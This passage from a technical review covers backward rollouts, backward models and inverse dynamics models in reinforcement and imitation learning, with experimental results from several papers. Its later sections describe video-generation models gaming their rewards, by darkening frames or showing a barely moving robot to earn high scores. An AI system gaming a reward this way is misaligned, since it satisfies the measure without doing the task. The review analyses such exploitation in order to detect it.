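which is the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ given that its return $R$ was above a threshold $L$. The threshold rises as the agent improves, because its best trajectories improve too. The resulting model describes how the agent arrives in a state on its successful attempts, which may differ from how it usually arrives there.

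The rollouts helped most where rewards were hard to find. In a grid of four rooms with a reward only at the goal, Goyal and colleagues gave the agent a true backward model. On a 19 × 19 grid, several runs of the ordinary algorithm failed to converge, while every run with backward rollouts succeeded. Prioritized experience replay, which trains selectively on recorded steps, was competitive with their method on an 11 × 11 grid but fell behind on a 15 × 15 one.

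Learned models helped too. A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze could reach more than 63 per cent of the maze after 155 training steps, compared with 275 without the rollouts. On simulated walking tasks, the rollouts sped up two established algorithms, TRPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). The largest improvement over SAC was on Ant, another four-legged robot. The size of the improvement over SAC is uncertain because the SAC baseline had only two runs per task, compared with five for the new method.

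These walking experiments used rollouts of 10 to 50 steps, with 50 for Ant. These lengths are surprising because Goyal and colleagues say it is hard to make any model accurate for more than about ten steps, and BMPO used a single backward step on Ant. Imitation may tolerate the errors because it only needs an action that suits the imagined state. A 50-step rollout could describe any real route poorly and still contain many sensible state-action pairs.

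Long rollouts hurt performance when the agent relied on them too heavily. In some grids, agents that made many updates from long rollouts reached the maximum reward early, but then their average reward collapsed. On the walking tasks, making 20 imitation updates for every five ordinary ones worked well only when rollouts were shortened from 20 steps to 10. Goyal and colleagues also found that an untrained backward model did worse than a trained one, so the benefit did not come merely from random exploration around good states.

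### Demonstrated states

An expert's demonstrations can supply end states even when there is no reward. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, trains a policy to repeat the expert's action in each demonstrated state. But a small mistake can take the robot into a state the expert never visited. The policy has no guidance there, so it is likely to make another mistake and drift further away. Backward rollouts from demonstrated states can teach the policy how to return to them.

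Schroecker and colleagues derive such a method, GPRIL, from the aim of making a policy visit the demonstrated states more often. Let $d(\bar{s})$ be the share of time that the policy spends in a demonstrated state $\bar{s}$. This depends on where the agent was one step earlier:

$$d(\bar{s}) = \sum_{s,a} d(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,p(\bar{s} \mid s, a)$$

To find out how to change the policy's parameters $\theta$, we differentiate both sides and divide by $d(\bar{s})$. The weights in the sum then become the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives to each predecessor, so the result is an average over predecessors:

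$$\nabla_\theta \log d(\bar{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim p(s,a \mid \bar{s})} \left[ \nabla_\theta \log d(s) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) \right]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log d(s)$ has the same form as the left-hand side, so we can replace it with an average over the states one step further back, and so on. What remains is a sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$ over all the earlier steps. GPRIL multiplies each term by $\gamma$ for every step further back, which gives the approximation

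$$\nabla_\theta \log d(\bar{s}) \propto \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim B(\cdot \mid \bar{s})} \left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) \right]$$

where $B$ is the distribution of states and actions a random number of steps before $\bar{s}$, with smaller gaps more likely. In practice, the agent samples something it might have done shortly before reaching a demonstrated state and makes that action more likely. It also imitates the expert's own actions if the demonstrations include them.

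An agent can improve by imitating its own moves that led to demonstrated states. Suppose the robot moves left and right equally often from cell 4, and the dock is a demonstrated state. Every move from cell 4 that put it in the dock one step later went right, so imitating those moves makes "right" more likely. Of the moves it made from cell 4 a hundred steps before being in the dock, about half went left and half right, so their effects nearly cancel. Such distant moves add mostly noise, which is why GPRIL discounts them.

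GPRIL trains on pairs of states from the agent's own recent trajectories, on average ten steps apart in the simulated tasks. Its model generates the earlier state first and then an action given both states, whereas the method of Goyal and colleagues generates the action first.

When a simulated robot arm had to insert a flexible clip, GPRIL had a higher median success rate than GAIL, a leading imitation method at the time, and both beat behaviour cloning. GPRIL also needed several orders of magnitude fewer environment steps than GAIL. In a second simulated task, the researchers provided 25 demonstrations of inserting a peg into a hole. GPRIL succeeded about as often when it received only the final state of each demonstration as when it received every state. With only the final states, it also learned to insert the peg faster, presumably because it no longer had to follow the expert's route.

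Schroecker and colleagues then trained a physical robot with 20 demonstrations, which they gave by guiding the arm by hand and which recorded states but no actions. The robot learned to insert the peg even when the angle of the hole varied, and collecting and training on 2,000 attempts took 16.5 hours. However, this was the best of several runs, and results varied a lot between them. The researchers attribute the variation to factors outside the agent's control, such as wrong readings from the unit that held the hole.

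*Robust Imitation of a Few Demonstrations with a Backwards Model* (Park and Wong, 2022) studies a harder case, in which the agent cannot practise in the environment. Its method, BMIL, trains a backward model on the demonstrations alone, generates short rollouts from every demonstrated state, and trains a policy on the demonstrations and rollouts together. With so little data, the backward model would mostly reproduce the demonstrated paths, so BMIL makes the first imagined action of each rollout more random than the model's prediction.

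The demonstrations all began at or near one starting state. Park and Wong then tested how often the policy completed the task from starting states it had not seen:

| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | BMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 5 | 12.1% | 14.6% |
| Picking up and placing an object | 10 | 4.1% | 17.5% |
| Point agent in three mazes | 20 | 49.0%, 36.8%, 33.7% | 47.8%, 38.6%, 38.9% |
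| Ant in three mazes | 20 | 63.0%, 33.2%, 21.7% | 64.8%, 29.1%, 17.6% |
| Moving a ball with a robotic hand | 20 | 7.9% | 13.3% |

BMIL's clearest gains were in picking up an object and moving a ball, but the robot still failed from more than four out of five new starting states in those tasks. BMIL did worse than cloning in two of the three Ant mazes. Park and Wong suggest that the model may need a better internal representation of the state for a body as complex as the Ant's. Cloning did not improve with up to 20 times as many updates, so the gains on the pushing and placing tasks did not come from extra computation.

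Replacing the backward model with a forward one on those two tasks gave almost the same results as cloning (12.4 and 4.1 per cent). This comparison is weak evidence about which direction is more accurate. The forward version takes its actions from the policy it is training, so the policy learns to imitate what it already does, whereas the backward version takes them from a model of the expert's behaviour, and its rollouts lead towards the demonstrated path.

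BMIL also assumes that moves are reversible and that the robot can recover from any state. These assumptions fail if the robot pushes an object off the table. A backward model trained only on successes has no data about falling objects and could generate a rollout in which the object returns to the table. The policy would then learn an action for a state from which the robot cannot recover.

### States in a fixed dataset

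Errors in imagined data are especially serious in offline reinforcement learning, because the agent can't discover them by trying things out. In 2021, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination*, proposed backward rollouts as a cautious way to add to a fixed dataset. Their method, ROMI, works as follows:

1. Train a backward model on the dataset to predict the previous state and the reward.
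2. Train a backward policy, a conditional variational autoencoder, to generate varied actions like those in the data.
3. Draw end states from the dataset and generate a short backward rollout from each.
4. Mix the imagined transitions with the real ones and train an existing offline algorithm on all of them.

ROMI does not pick the end states for their value. The offline algorithm has to work out which of the imagined routes are useful.

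*Cross-Domain Generalization with Reverse Dynamics Models in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Stoyanova and Tavakol, 2025) explains why ROMI's rollouts should be safer than forward ones. Suppose the data contain a route from state A to the goal, and a forward model imagines a path from A to some unfamiliar state B. If the agent overestimates the value of B, it will leave the good route and head there. If it doesn't, the imagined path changes nothing. A backward rollout instead leads from B to A. It cannot lead the agent away from A, and if the agent ever reaches B, it has learned a way to the goal. Researchers therefore call reverse imagination conservative.

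Wang and colleagues tested this on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For the maze tasks they combined ROMI with BCQ, an offline algorithm that chooses only among actions similar to those in its training data. The recorded trajectories never hit a wall, so the agent and its models had no information about walls.

In the U-shaped maze with a reward only near the goal, BCQ scored 41.1 alone, 8.1 with forward rollouts, and 139.5 with ROMI's backward rollouts. The agent in the recorded data never stayed in one place, so the agent trained with BCQ alone reached the goal but then kept moving in and out of the rewarded area. ROMI's agent learned to stay near the goal, while the agent trained on forward rollouts ran into walls.

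Forward rollouts did better in some other mazes. In a medium-sized maze, they scored 93.6 and backward rollouts scored 82.4, though the forward results varied widely across the three runs. In one Ant maze, BCQ alone scored 75.3 and ROMI scored 68.7. Wang and colleagues point out that forward rollouts did relatively well in mazes with fewer obstacles or wider passages.

ROMI's scores also depended on the backward policy. In the Ant mazes, they averaged 42.3 with the autoencoder and 31.4 with a simpler backward policy, compared with 20.8 for BCQ alone. The autoencoder's more varied actions apparently gave the algorithm more useful routes to choose from.

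ROMI's advantage was less clear outside the mazes. Wang and colleagues combined ROMI with CQL, another offline algorithm, which learns deliberately cautious value estimates, and tested it on 12 datasets from simulated walking and running robots. The best existing forward-model method scored higher than ROMI on eight of them, including all four for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. They suggest that forward models are less risky where there are no obstacles. They also expect ROMI to perform poorly if a dataset contains no good trajectories, because a safe route to a recorded state helps little if nothing worthwhile follows.

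### How far the conservatism argument holds

The argument guarantees only that the end state is real. The imagined starting state may be unreachable, and the imagined action may not lead where the model predicts. As with the value updates in the corridor, an unreachable starting state does little direct harm, but a wrong transition from a state the agent visits can mislead it.

Backward rollouts can produce such transitions in a maze where a wall separates two passages and the goal is in the right-hand one. The data contain no collisions, so the model has no information about the wall. Starting from a real state in the right-hand passage, it could generate a predecessor inside the wall, and a few steps later one in the left-hand passage. In forward order, this rollout starts in a place the robot really visits and passes through the wall to the goal. Q-learning then spreads the goal's value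 back along this route, so the robot learns to drive into the wall from the left-hand passage. This is the same mistake attributed to forward models in the argument.

BCQ's restriction to familiar actions does not prevent this. ROMI adds the imagined transitions to BCQ's training data, so an action that passes through a wall in one of them counts as familiar.

The argument also assumes that the backward model is about as accurate as a forward one and that most errors involve states outside the dataset. Wang and colleagues measured both models and found the backward one's accuracy comparable, "if not worse". For BMPO on Ant, however, the backward model was much less accurate than the forward one.

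In *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It*, Lyu, Li and Lu (2022) provide direct evidence against relying on rollout direction alone. They built RiskWorld, a square area with a danger zone in the middle, where an episode ends when the agent enters the zone. They trained a forward and a backward model on 10,000 steps of data from a random policy, then generated 10,000 transitions with each model using three-step rollouts. Both models produced many states in the danger zone, and the backward model also produced many outside the square.

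The states outside the square could be mostly harmless, since the agent can't reach them. States in the danger zone are more worrying, because a rollout that passes through the zone makes a fatal route look passable. RiskWorld shows that a backward model can generate impossible data even when every rollout ends in a real state. But Lyu and colleagues did not train agents on these data, so the test does not measure how much damage each model would have done.

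### Keeping only the transitions on which two models agree

As a remedy, Lyu and colleagues propose CABI, which trains a forward and a backward model and uses each to check the other. When the backward model generates a predecessor, the forward model predicts the next state from it, and CABI measures how far that prediction is from the state the backward model started with. It uses the backward model to check forward steps in the same way. It then keeps the 20 per cent of transitions in each batch with the smallest discrepancies. In RiskWorld, this removed the illegal and dangerous states.

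To measure the benefit, Lyu and colleagues trained BCQ on 12 datasets from Adroit, a simulated robotic hand that performs tasks such as hammering a nail. The table gives average scores for these tasks and for the mazes in ROMI's experiments:

| Imagined data added to BCQ | Six simple mazes (Wang and colleagues) | Six Ant mazes (Wang and colleagues) | Twelve Adroit datasets (Lyu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
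| None | 40.6 | 20.8 | 39.7 |
| Forward | 32.3 | 35.8 | 43.4 |
| Backward | 105.0 | 42.3 | 43.9 |
| Both, unfiltered | Not tested | Not tested | 44.1 |
| Both, filtered by agreement | Not tested | Not tested | 50.6 |

The direction of the rollouts mattered a great deal in the simple mazes but hardly at all on Adroit, where filtering helped more than either direction did. Backward rollouts alone lowered the score on two pen-twirling datasets, from 44.0 to 36.8 and from 68.9 to 60.9. The gains were also uneven across datasets, which the averages don't show. About half of CABI's total improvement over BCQ came from a single dataset of the hand moving a ball, where the score rose from 41.6 to 105.9.

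Using less imagined data does not fully explain the improvement. On four of the datasets, Lyu and colleagues found that CABI did better than both a version that kept a random 20 per cent of transitions and one that kept the 20 per cent on which an ensemble of networks disagreed least. CABI's benefit was smaller with TD3BC, an offline algorithm that includes an imitation term. Across 15 datasets from simulated walking and running robots, the average score rose from 65.3 to 68.0.

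Agreement between the models still does not prove that a transition is possible. CABI's forward and backward models share their training data, like the networks in an ensemble, so both could predict a route through a wall that does not show up in the data.

Like Scheinker's round-trip check, the filter can also reject correct transitions. If the robot bumps into the wall beyond cell 7, the forward model may correctly predict that it stays in cell 7, while the backward model returns cell 6, the other valid predecessor. CABI might then discard the step. CABI also always keeps 20 per cent of a batch, however many of the transitions are good.

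### Joining an imagined past to an imagined future

Backward rollouts can connect new starting points to recorded states, but the steps after those states still have to come from the data. *BiTrajDiff* uses diffusion models to generate both the steps leading to a recorded state and the steps following it, then joins them at that state.

A test with two rooms shows why joining imagined pasts to imagined futures might help. In the recorded data, the agent moved around in either the left or the right room but never went through the door between them. An imagined past in the left room and an imagined future in the right room can meet at a recorded state near the door, which creates a route between the rooms. Methods that generated data in only one direction in time rarely produced such a route.

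The models also take a desired return as input, so that they generate promising trajectories. One filter then removes trajectories whose states look unusual compared with the dataset, and another keeps those with the highest total predicted reward.

The experiments included a comparison with RTDiff, a method that generates only backward trajectories. Yang and Wang (2025), in *RTDiff*, also use a diffusion model and report that their method significantly improves several offline algorithms. The *BiTrajDiff* experiments provide a test of RTDiff by other researchers, although these researchers were promoting a competing method. They used TD3BC and another offline algorithm, IQL:

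| Tasks | Algorithm | No imagined data | RTDiff | *BiTrajDiff* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine walking and running datasets | IQL | 79.1 | 80.4 | 85.5 |
| | TD3BC | 75.1 | 78.6 | 83.5 |
| Six mazes | IQL | 51.2 | 61.0 | 69.7 |
| | TD3BC | 34.5 | 38.0 | 45.6 |
| Three kitchen datasets | IQL | 57.3 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| | TD3BC | 6.9 | 5.8 | 15.1 |

RTDiff improved the average in five of the six comparisons, mostly by a few points, so other researchers reproduced the basic benefit of backward data. *BiTrajDiff* had the highest average in all six. *BiTrajDiff* also tested each direction alone, and found that backward trajectories helped substantially and forward ones moderately, but that using both worked best.

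Without the filters, training was highly volatile, which the researchers attribute to poor or even illegal states in the imagined data. Adding 30 to 50 per cent as much imagined data as real data worked well, but adding an equal amount made performance very unstable.

Selecting trajectories by predicted reward also risks favoring those whose reward the model overestimates. If every imagined trajectory would really earn 10, but the reward model is wrong by up to 3 in either direction, the trajectories with the highest predictions will be the ones whose reward it overestimates most. The filter for unusual states limits this problem only if the largest overestimates occur in unusual states.

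### A test on robots with different bodies

Stoyanova and Tavakol compared ROMI, CABI and BMIL in a setting that none of the three was designed for. They trained agents mostly on data from simulated robots with altered body masses and tested them on robots with the original masses. They used eight datasets, four for the one-legged Hopper and four for the two-legged Walker2D, and kept the same settings for all of them, with a rollout length of five steps.

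ROMI averaged 62.6 over the eight datasets, CABI 47.5 and BMIL 23.5. BMIL's low score is unsurprising, because it imitates the recorded behaviour, good or bad, and some of the datasets came from a random or half-trained policy. ROMI also outscored DARA, a method designed for changed environments, on every dataset. DARA averaged 36.8.

A version of ROMI with forward rollouts averaged 61.3, almost as much as the backward version. On one Hopper dataset it scored 70.1, against 47.1 for backward rollouts. Backward rollouts did clearly better on the datasets from random policies, scoring 24.2 against 12.7 for Hopper and 12.4 against 5.4 for Walker2D. On the other three Walker2D datasets, the two directions were within a point of each other. These tasks have no walls to drive into, so the result fits ROMI's earlier advantage in mazes and its mixed record elsewhere.

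CABI's poor result is harder to explain. Stoyanova and Tavakol suggest that its forward model and added caution limited its performance. The filter may be responsible, because it keeps only the transitions on which the models agree most, and these may be the ones most like the existing data. An agent that has to cope with a different body probably benefits from more variety. The forward model is an unlikely cause, because forward rollouts did well on their own.

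Stoyanova and Tavakol also extended ROMI with a network that infers the current robot's dynamics and passes this information to the backward model. The extended version, CARI, averaged 63.5, less than a point above ROMI. Their comparison did not include BCQ without imagined data, so it cannot show how much the rollouts contributed to any of these scores.

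## Inferring the action between two observed states

A backward rollout has to supply both the states and the actions of an imagined past. In a video of a robot, only the commands are missing, and an inverse dynamics model can infer them. The correct answer again comes from Bayes' rule:

$$p(a \mid s, s') \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,p(s' \mid s, a)$$

An action is a likely explanation if the agent often chooses it in $s$ and it often leads from $s$ to $s'$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of these two events, divided by the sum of such products over all actions so that the results add up to 1.

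If only one action can lead from $s$ to $s'$, it has probability 1 under any policy that ever takes it. For example, a robot that went from cell 3 to cell 4 must have moved right. The policy matters when several actions could have had the same result. Suppose the robot can also wait, and there is a wall beyond cell 7. If it is in cell 7 at two consecutive time steps, it either waited or drove into the wall. If it waits there 15 per cent of the time and drives right 5 per cent of the time, the probability that it waited is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75 per cent. If it chooses every action equally often, the probability is 50 per cent.

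An imitator could copy either action here, since both leave the robot in cell 7. Ambiguity does more harm when two actions share one outcome but differ in others. Suppose the robot can also dash right, which moves it one cell half the time and two cells otherwise. A demonstrator dashes 80 per cent of the time and makes an ordinary move right the other 20 per cent. It advances two cells 40 per cent of the time and one cell 60 per cent of the time, and two thirds of the one-cell advances are dashes. An inverse model trained on a robot that uses both actions equally often assigns a higher probability to the ordinary move for a one-cell advance. If we label every one-cell advance as an ordinary move, the imitator will dash only 40 per cent of the time. Sampling the labels from the correct probabilities for this demonstrator would give 40 + 60 × 2/3 = 80 per cent.

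### Why a missing action is easier to infer than a missing state

An action usually takes far fewer numbers to describe than a state. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) used a version of the simulated robot Ant with 111 numbers in each state and only 8 in each action. Ye, He and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training* that the small number of possible actions in video lets a model learn to predict them accurately from limited labelled data. The model can also use frames from well before and after the action.

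Errors in the labels don't compound, because each label depends on recorded states and a wrong label for one step does not affect the input for the next.

The advantage shrinks if the recording leaves out part of the state. A camera image may not show how hard a gripper is squeezing, so different commands can produce the same two frames. A network that minimises squared error will then return a value somewhere between those commands.

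### Labelling recordings

Video without recorded actions is much easier to find than video with them. An inverse dynamics model makes it usable for imitation:

1. Collect a modest amount of experience with both states and actions.
2. Train an inverse dynamics model on it.
3. Use the model to label recordings that show only states.
4. Train a policy to imitate the labelled recordings.

Torabi and colleagues had an agent gather the initial experience by acting at random for 1,000 steps in CartPole, 2,000 in MountainCar (where a car has to reach a target point), 5,000 in Reacher (where a robot arm has to touch a target) and 500,000 in Ant. They then labelled each step of an expert's demonstrations with the action that was most likely under the model.

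The resulting policies matched the expert on CartPole and did almost as well on Ant as GAIL, which had access to the expert's actions. They did worse than the other methods on MountainCar. GAIL needed at least 40 times as many environment steps to reach the same performance.

An agent that acts at random gives the inverse model a roughly uniform prior over actions and rarely reaches the states an expert does. To address this, in an extended version the agent acts with its imitation policy, retrains the inverse model on the results and relabels the demonstrations. This improved performance, but on Ant it took between 600,000 and 9.7 million further steps. The new prior is the agent's own policy rather than the expert's, so where two actions are hard to tell apart, repetition could entrench the agent's first guess. Torabi and colleagues measured how well the policies performed but did not report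 how many labels were correct.

OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) applied the procedure to online videos of people playing Minecraft. Its inverse dynamics model learned from 2,000 hours of gameplay with recorded actions. According to Ye and colleagues, who reuse the model, it identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy and accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in mouse movements.

An inverse model can have high average accuracy and still label rare frames poorly. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that label errors are concentrated at the edges of the data, where the model has seen few examples. If 95 per cent of frames are ordinary and the model labels them with 98 per cent accuracy, its overall accuracy is almost 96 per cent even if it labels only half of the remaining frames correctly. But those rare frames may show how to recover from a mistake, which an imitation learner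 particularly needs to learn.

Direct measurements of this effect are hard to find. Ye and colleagues tested the Minecraft model on real videos, using a score that weights rare and common actions equally, and the model scored 0.87 out of 1. This is lower than its 90.6 per cent accuracy on key presses, as one would expect if rare actions are harder to label. However, the two measures differ in other ways, and the later test used clips of only 16 frames, which the model labels less accurately than longer ones.

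### When labelling beats direct imitation

If some demonstrations come with actions, an agent could simply imitate those and ignore the rest. Robertson and Walter (2020), in *Concurrent Training Improves the Performance of Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, analyse when labelling the others is worthwhile. Their agent trains a first policy on the few demonstrations with actions, and then uses this policy, instead of random actions, to gather experience for the inverse model. They estimate roughly how many labelled samples direct imitation would need to reach the same error:

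$$D_{\text{direct}} = \left[D_0 + D_1(1 - u\epsilon_0)\right] \frac{\lVert \pi^* \rVert}{\lVert M^* \rVert}$$

Here $D_0$ is the number of samples that came with actions, and $D_1$ is the number the agent gathered itself. The first policy has an error rate of $\epsilon_0$, and $u$ reflects how much a single mistake can hurt performance. The factor $1 - u\epsilon_0$ therefore discounts experience from states the expert would not have visited. The two norms measure how hard it is to learn the expert's policy, $\pi^*$, and the inverse model, $M^*$.

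Suppose $D_0$ is 100, $D_1$ is 1,000 and $u\epsilon_0$ is 0.5. If the policy is twice as hard to learn as the inverse model, labelling is equivalent to having 1,200 labelled samples. If the inverse model is ten times as hard to learn as the policy, labelling is equivalent to having only 60, and the agent would do better to imitate the original 100 directly. The analysis assumes a practically unlimited supply of real, unlabelled recordings of experts who sometimes make mistakes and recover. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that first predicts a future and then infers the actions to reach it.

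### Reading actions from generated video

In several robot systems from 2025 and 2026, a video model receives a camera image and an instruction and generates a video of the robot carrying out the task. An inverse dynamics model then converts the video into commands.

Unlike a real recording, a generated video may show a movement that no command could produce. If no action can lead from $s$ to $s'$, every product in Bayes' rule is zero and the result is undefined, but a neural network still returns an action. For example, if a generated video shows the robot in cell 2 and then in cell 5, a model trained on single steps will probably return "right". That command will move the real robot to cell 3, but the next command will be for a robot in cell 5.

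*Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes generated videos in which the robot's arm changes shape or jumps between frames. Commands inferred from such videos can fluctuate abruptly, and even a video without visible faults can lead to commands that exceed the robot's limits.

Some tests exclude these cases. *PoseDiff* (Zhang, Caprio and colleagues, 2025) trained a diffusion model to produce a smooth series of commands from each pair of consecutive video frames. The test used videos generated from 50 starting states for each of five simulated tasks, in which a robot arm picks up a grocery item and puts it in a basket. The robot executed the commands without further feedback from its camera and succeeded 58 to 68 per cent of the time. It never succeeded with commands from two other inverse models.

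These rates count only videos that plausibly showed the robot completing the task. Zhang and colleagues wanted to test the inverse model separately from the video model, which is reasonable, but they don't report how many videos they excluded. If half the videos were plausible and the others always led to failure, a success rate of 60 per cent would fall to 30 per cent across all attempts. The test also doesn't show whether anything in the inverse model's output indicates that a video is impossible.

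Real videos provide a cleaner test of the inverse model alone. In *VeriTouch*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extracted actions from 50 recordings held out of training, ten for each of five tasks, and replayed them on a physical robot from matching starting positions. The robot completed the task 94 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent when the actions came from the inverse model of Wang, Liu and colleagues. All the recordings came from tasks that the models had trained on, so these figures don't measure accuracy in situations that the training data barely covers.

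*VeriTouch* also generates videos, with matching signals from touch sensors on the gripper, and uses them to train other policies. Before extracting any actions, it discards samples that don't follow the instruction, look physically implausible, or show contact at a different time from the touch signals. Four policies trained only on real demonstrations had an average success rate of 19.4 per cent. Adding an equal number of generated demonstrations without these checks raised it to 22.9 per cent, and adding the same number of checked ones raised it to 33.8 per cent. These results suggest that most of the benefit of generated video depends on removing bad examples before the inverse model labels them.

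Wang, Liu and colleagues compare their system, which generates a video first, with direct imitation on 21 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Before they fine-tuned it with rewards, their system succeeded 45.8 per cent of the time. The published results for π0, a model that maps images and instructions straight to commands, average 46.5 per cent. Each system did better on ten tasks and they tied on the other, but the gaps on individual tasks were sometimes large. The video-based system put bread in a basket in 36 of 50 attempts, against 9 for π0, but passed a microphone from one hand to the other only once, against 49 times for π0.

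On a physical robot, the video system did better than π0 overall, especially on tasks outside its training data. The comparison isn't quite even, because π0 had a separate policy for each task while the video system used one model for all of them. The result suggests video prediction may help most where there are no demonstrations to imitate, although the two systems also differ in their original training.

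### Using an inverse model to judge generated video

An inverse dynamics model can also provide a signal for improving a video model, but the video model may learn to exploit the inverse dynamics model's errors instead of producing better videos.

Ye and colleagues used inferred actions to train models that generate Minecraft video from a sequence of game commands. The Video PreTraining model inferred the commands from each generated video, and the reward was the share of frames in which the inferred command matched the original. Reinforcement learning then made high-reward videos more likely. Agreement with the original commands rose from 0.70 to 0.81 for one model and from 0.77 to 0.83 for another, close to the 0.87 for real footage.

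However, the same inverse model supplied both the reward and the score, so a better score could come from exploiting that model. When Ye and colleagues instead used a reward that compared pixels with real footage, the video model exploited it by darkening the whole picture, because some of the training footage was dark. They argue that their own reward is more robust because brightness hardly affects the inferred actions, but this rules out only one way to exploit it. Two measures of visual quality that don't use the inverse model also improved, and people preferred the new videos for both quality and accuracy. But the human evaluation used only ten sampled videos for each type of model, and there was no dedicated test for exploitation.

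The score for real footage, 0.87, was treated as an upper limit. A generated video could in principle score higher if its movements were exaggerated, because the inverse model could then infer the actions more easily, so a score above 0.87 would have been a warning sign.

Executable Video Alignment (EVA), the fine-tuning method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, penalises inferred commands that are jerky or exceed the robot's limits on speed and acceleration. It cannot compare them with original commands, because its video model receives only images and a written instruction. On the 21 simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 45.8 to 52.3 per cent. People judged the robot's body and movement plausible in 91.4 per cent of videos, up from 70.5 per cent. The videos followed instructions about as well as before.

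Wang and colleagues checked for reward exploitation and found that, after prolonged training, some videos earned high rewards although the robot touched objects incorrectly, had an unrealistic shape or hardly moved. A motionless robot produces perfectly smooth commands, and the inverse model can apparently also return smooth commands for a robot that couldn't exist. To limit this exploitation, the team penalised large departures from the original video model and stopped training when they could see no further improvement in validation videos.

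They also repeated the test with a second inverse model that wasn't used in the reward. Success rose from 43.5 to 49.7 per cent, almost the same gain as before, so the improvement doesn't depend on quirks of the first model. But both inverse models learned from the same demonstrations, so they could have the same blind spots. The strongest evidence that EVA helps is that the simulated robot completed more tasks, because the inverse model doesn't determine whether a task was completed.

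*EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an inverse model to filter generated training examples. The system generates both a video and the commands that are supposed to produce it. A vision-language model checks whether the video shows the robot completing the task. The inverse model then infers commands from the video, and the system rejects the example if the inferred commands differ too much from the generated ones. The system trains on the examples that pass, then repeats the process.

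In one example, the video showed a stapler landing on a scale, but when the generated commands ran in a simulator, the gripper left the stapler on the table. The vision-language model accepted the example, and the inverse model rejected it.

The experiments used seven simulated tasks that were absent from the system's original training. One version replaced the inverse model with a simulator that ran the commands and kept only those that completed the task. The table shows success rates after each round of training:

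| Check on the commands | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 37.9% | 42.7% | 39.6% | 43.7% |
| Inverse model | 26.9% | 58.3% | 66.6% | 63.6% | 68.0% |
| Simulator | 26.9% | 66.4% | 69.3% | 73.2% | 72.7% |

Zhou and colleagues tested the filter on 700 generated examples, 208 of which succeeded in the simulator. Of the examples the vision-language model accepted on its own, 68 per cent were successes. Adding the inverse model raised this to 86 per cent and cut accepted failures from 63 to 15, but it also reduced the share of all successful examples that passed from 64 to 44 per cent. The inverse model had learned only from other tasks, so this is a useful test outside its training data. But the model had to judge whether commands fit a video, which is easier than supplying correct labels.

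The inverse model and threshold used to filter examples stayed fixed through all four rounds, so the generator could have learned what passes. The share of planned examples that the system kept tripled, from 19 per cent in the first round to 57 per cent in the fourth, while the success rate of the policies that generated them rose by a factor of about 2.4, from 26.9 to 63.6 per cent. The faster rise in acceptance could mean that the videos had become clearer or that the generator had learned to satisfy the filter. Measuring the filter's reliability in each round would help distinguish these explanations, but the test gives only a pooled figure.

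Training on only the latest round's examples lowered success from 60.5 per cent after the second round to 53.6 per cent after the fourth. Keeping the earlier examples prevented this decline. The final policies improved on success measured in the simulator, which is independent of the filter. On three tasks with a physical robot, success rose from 20.0 to 76.7 per cent, although each policy had only ten attempts per task.

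### Backward and inverse prediction as training signals

Σ-LeWM, Zu and colleagues' system, plans with its forward model alone, so it does not act on inferred actions or states. It uses backward and inverse prediction only during training, to help shape how it encodes camera images.

For the backward task, the system combines the code of the next image with the action just taken, then has to pick the correct earlier code from a batch of 128 examples. The inverse task works the same way, but the system matches a pair of consecutive codes to the action between them. Both tasks encourage the codes to retain information about how the robot reached a state and what it did. The system never has to generate a previous state, so a mistake in either task can't become the next step of a rollout.

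Zu and colleagues compared Σ-LeWM with LeWM, the model it extends, on five simulated tasks. The table also includes LeWM with the extra forward predictions that Σ-LeWM uses, and a version of Σ-LeWM that applies the backward task directly to the code used for planning instead of to a separate transformation of it:

| Task | LeWM | LeWM with extra forward predictions | Backward task applied directly | Σ-LeWM |
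|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 90.0% | 88.9% | 81.7% | 94.5% |
| Moving between two rooms | 90.9% | 92.8% | 87.3% | 92.4% |
| Reaching with an arm | 86.0% | 83.6% | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Moving a cube | 66.5% | 71.0% | 71.7% | 82.6% |
| Handling several objects | 57.7% | 53.6% | 76.3% | 80.7% |

Σ-LeWM's advantage was large on the last two tasks and small or absent on the others. The extra forward predictions can't explain this advantage, because they helped only a little with the cube and not at all with several objects. Two other systems that add inverse prediction without backward prediction scored about 60 per cent on the task with several objects. This suggests that backward prediction matters on that task, although those systems also differ in other ways.

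Applying the backward task directly to the planning code made the system perform worse than LeWM on the first three tasks. Backward prediction can therefore harm planning by distorting that code, even though its errors never enter a rollout.

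## Inferring a person's goals from a simulated past

An inverse dynamics model needs two observed states to infer an action. Sometimes we have only one, such as a room that someone has just left, and want to know what that person was trying to achieve.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a room to reach a door. A vase is in the way, and Alice, who gave the instructions, forgot to mention it. But Alice has been using the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot should avoid it too.

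Suppose Alice has crossed the room once, and that she knocks the vase over 80 per cent of the time if she doesn't care about it and 5 per cent of the time if she does. The probability of finding the vase intact is then 0.20 if she doesn't care and 0.95 if she does. If we considered both equally likely beforehand, the probability that she cares is now 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83 per cent. If she has crossed three times and the vase is still intact, it is 99 per cent.

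### Adding up every possible past

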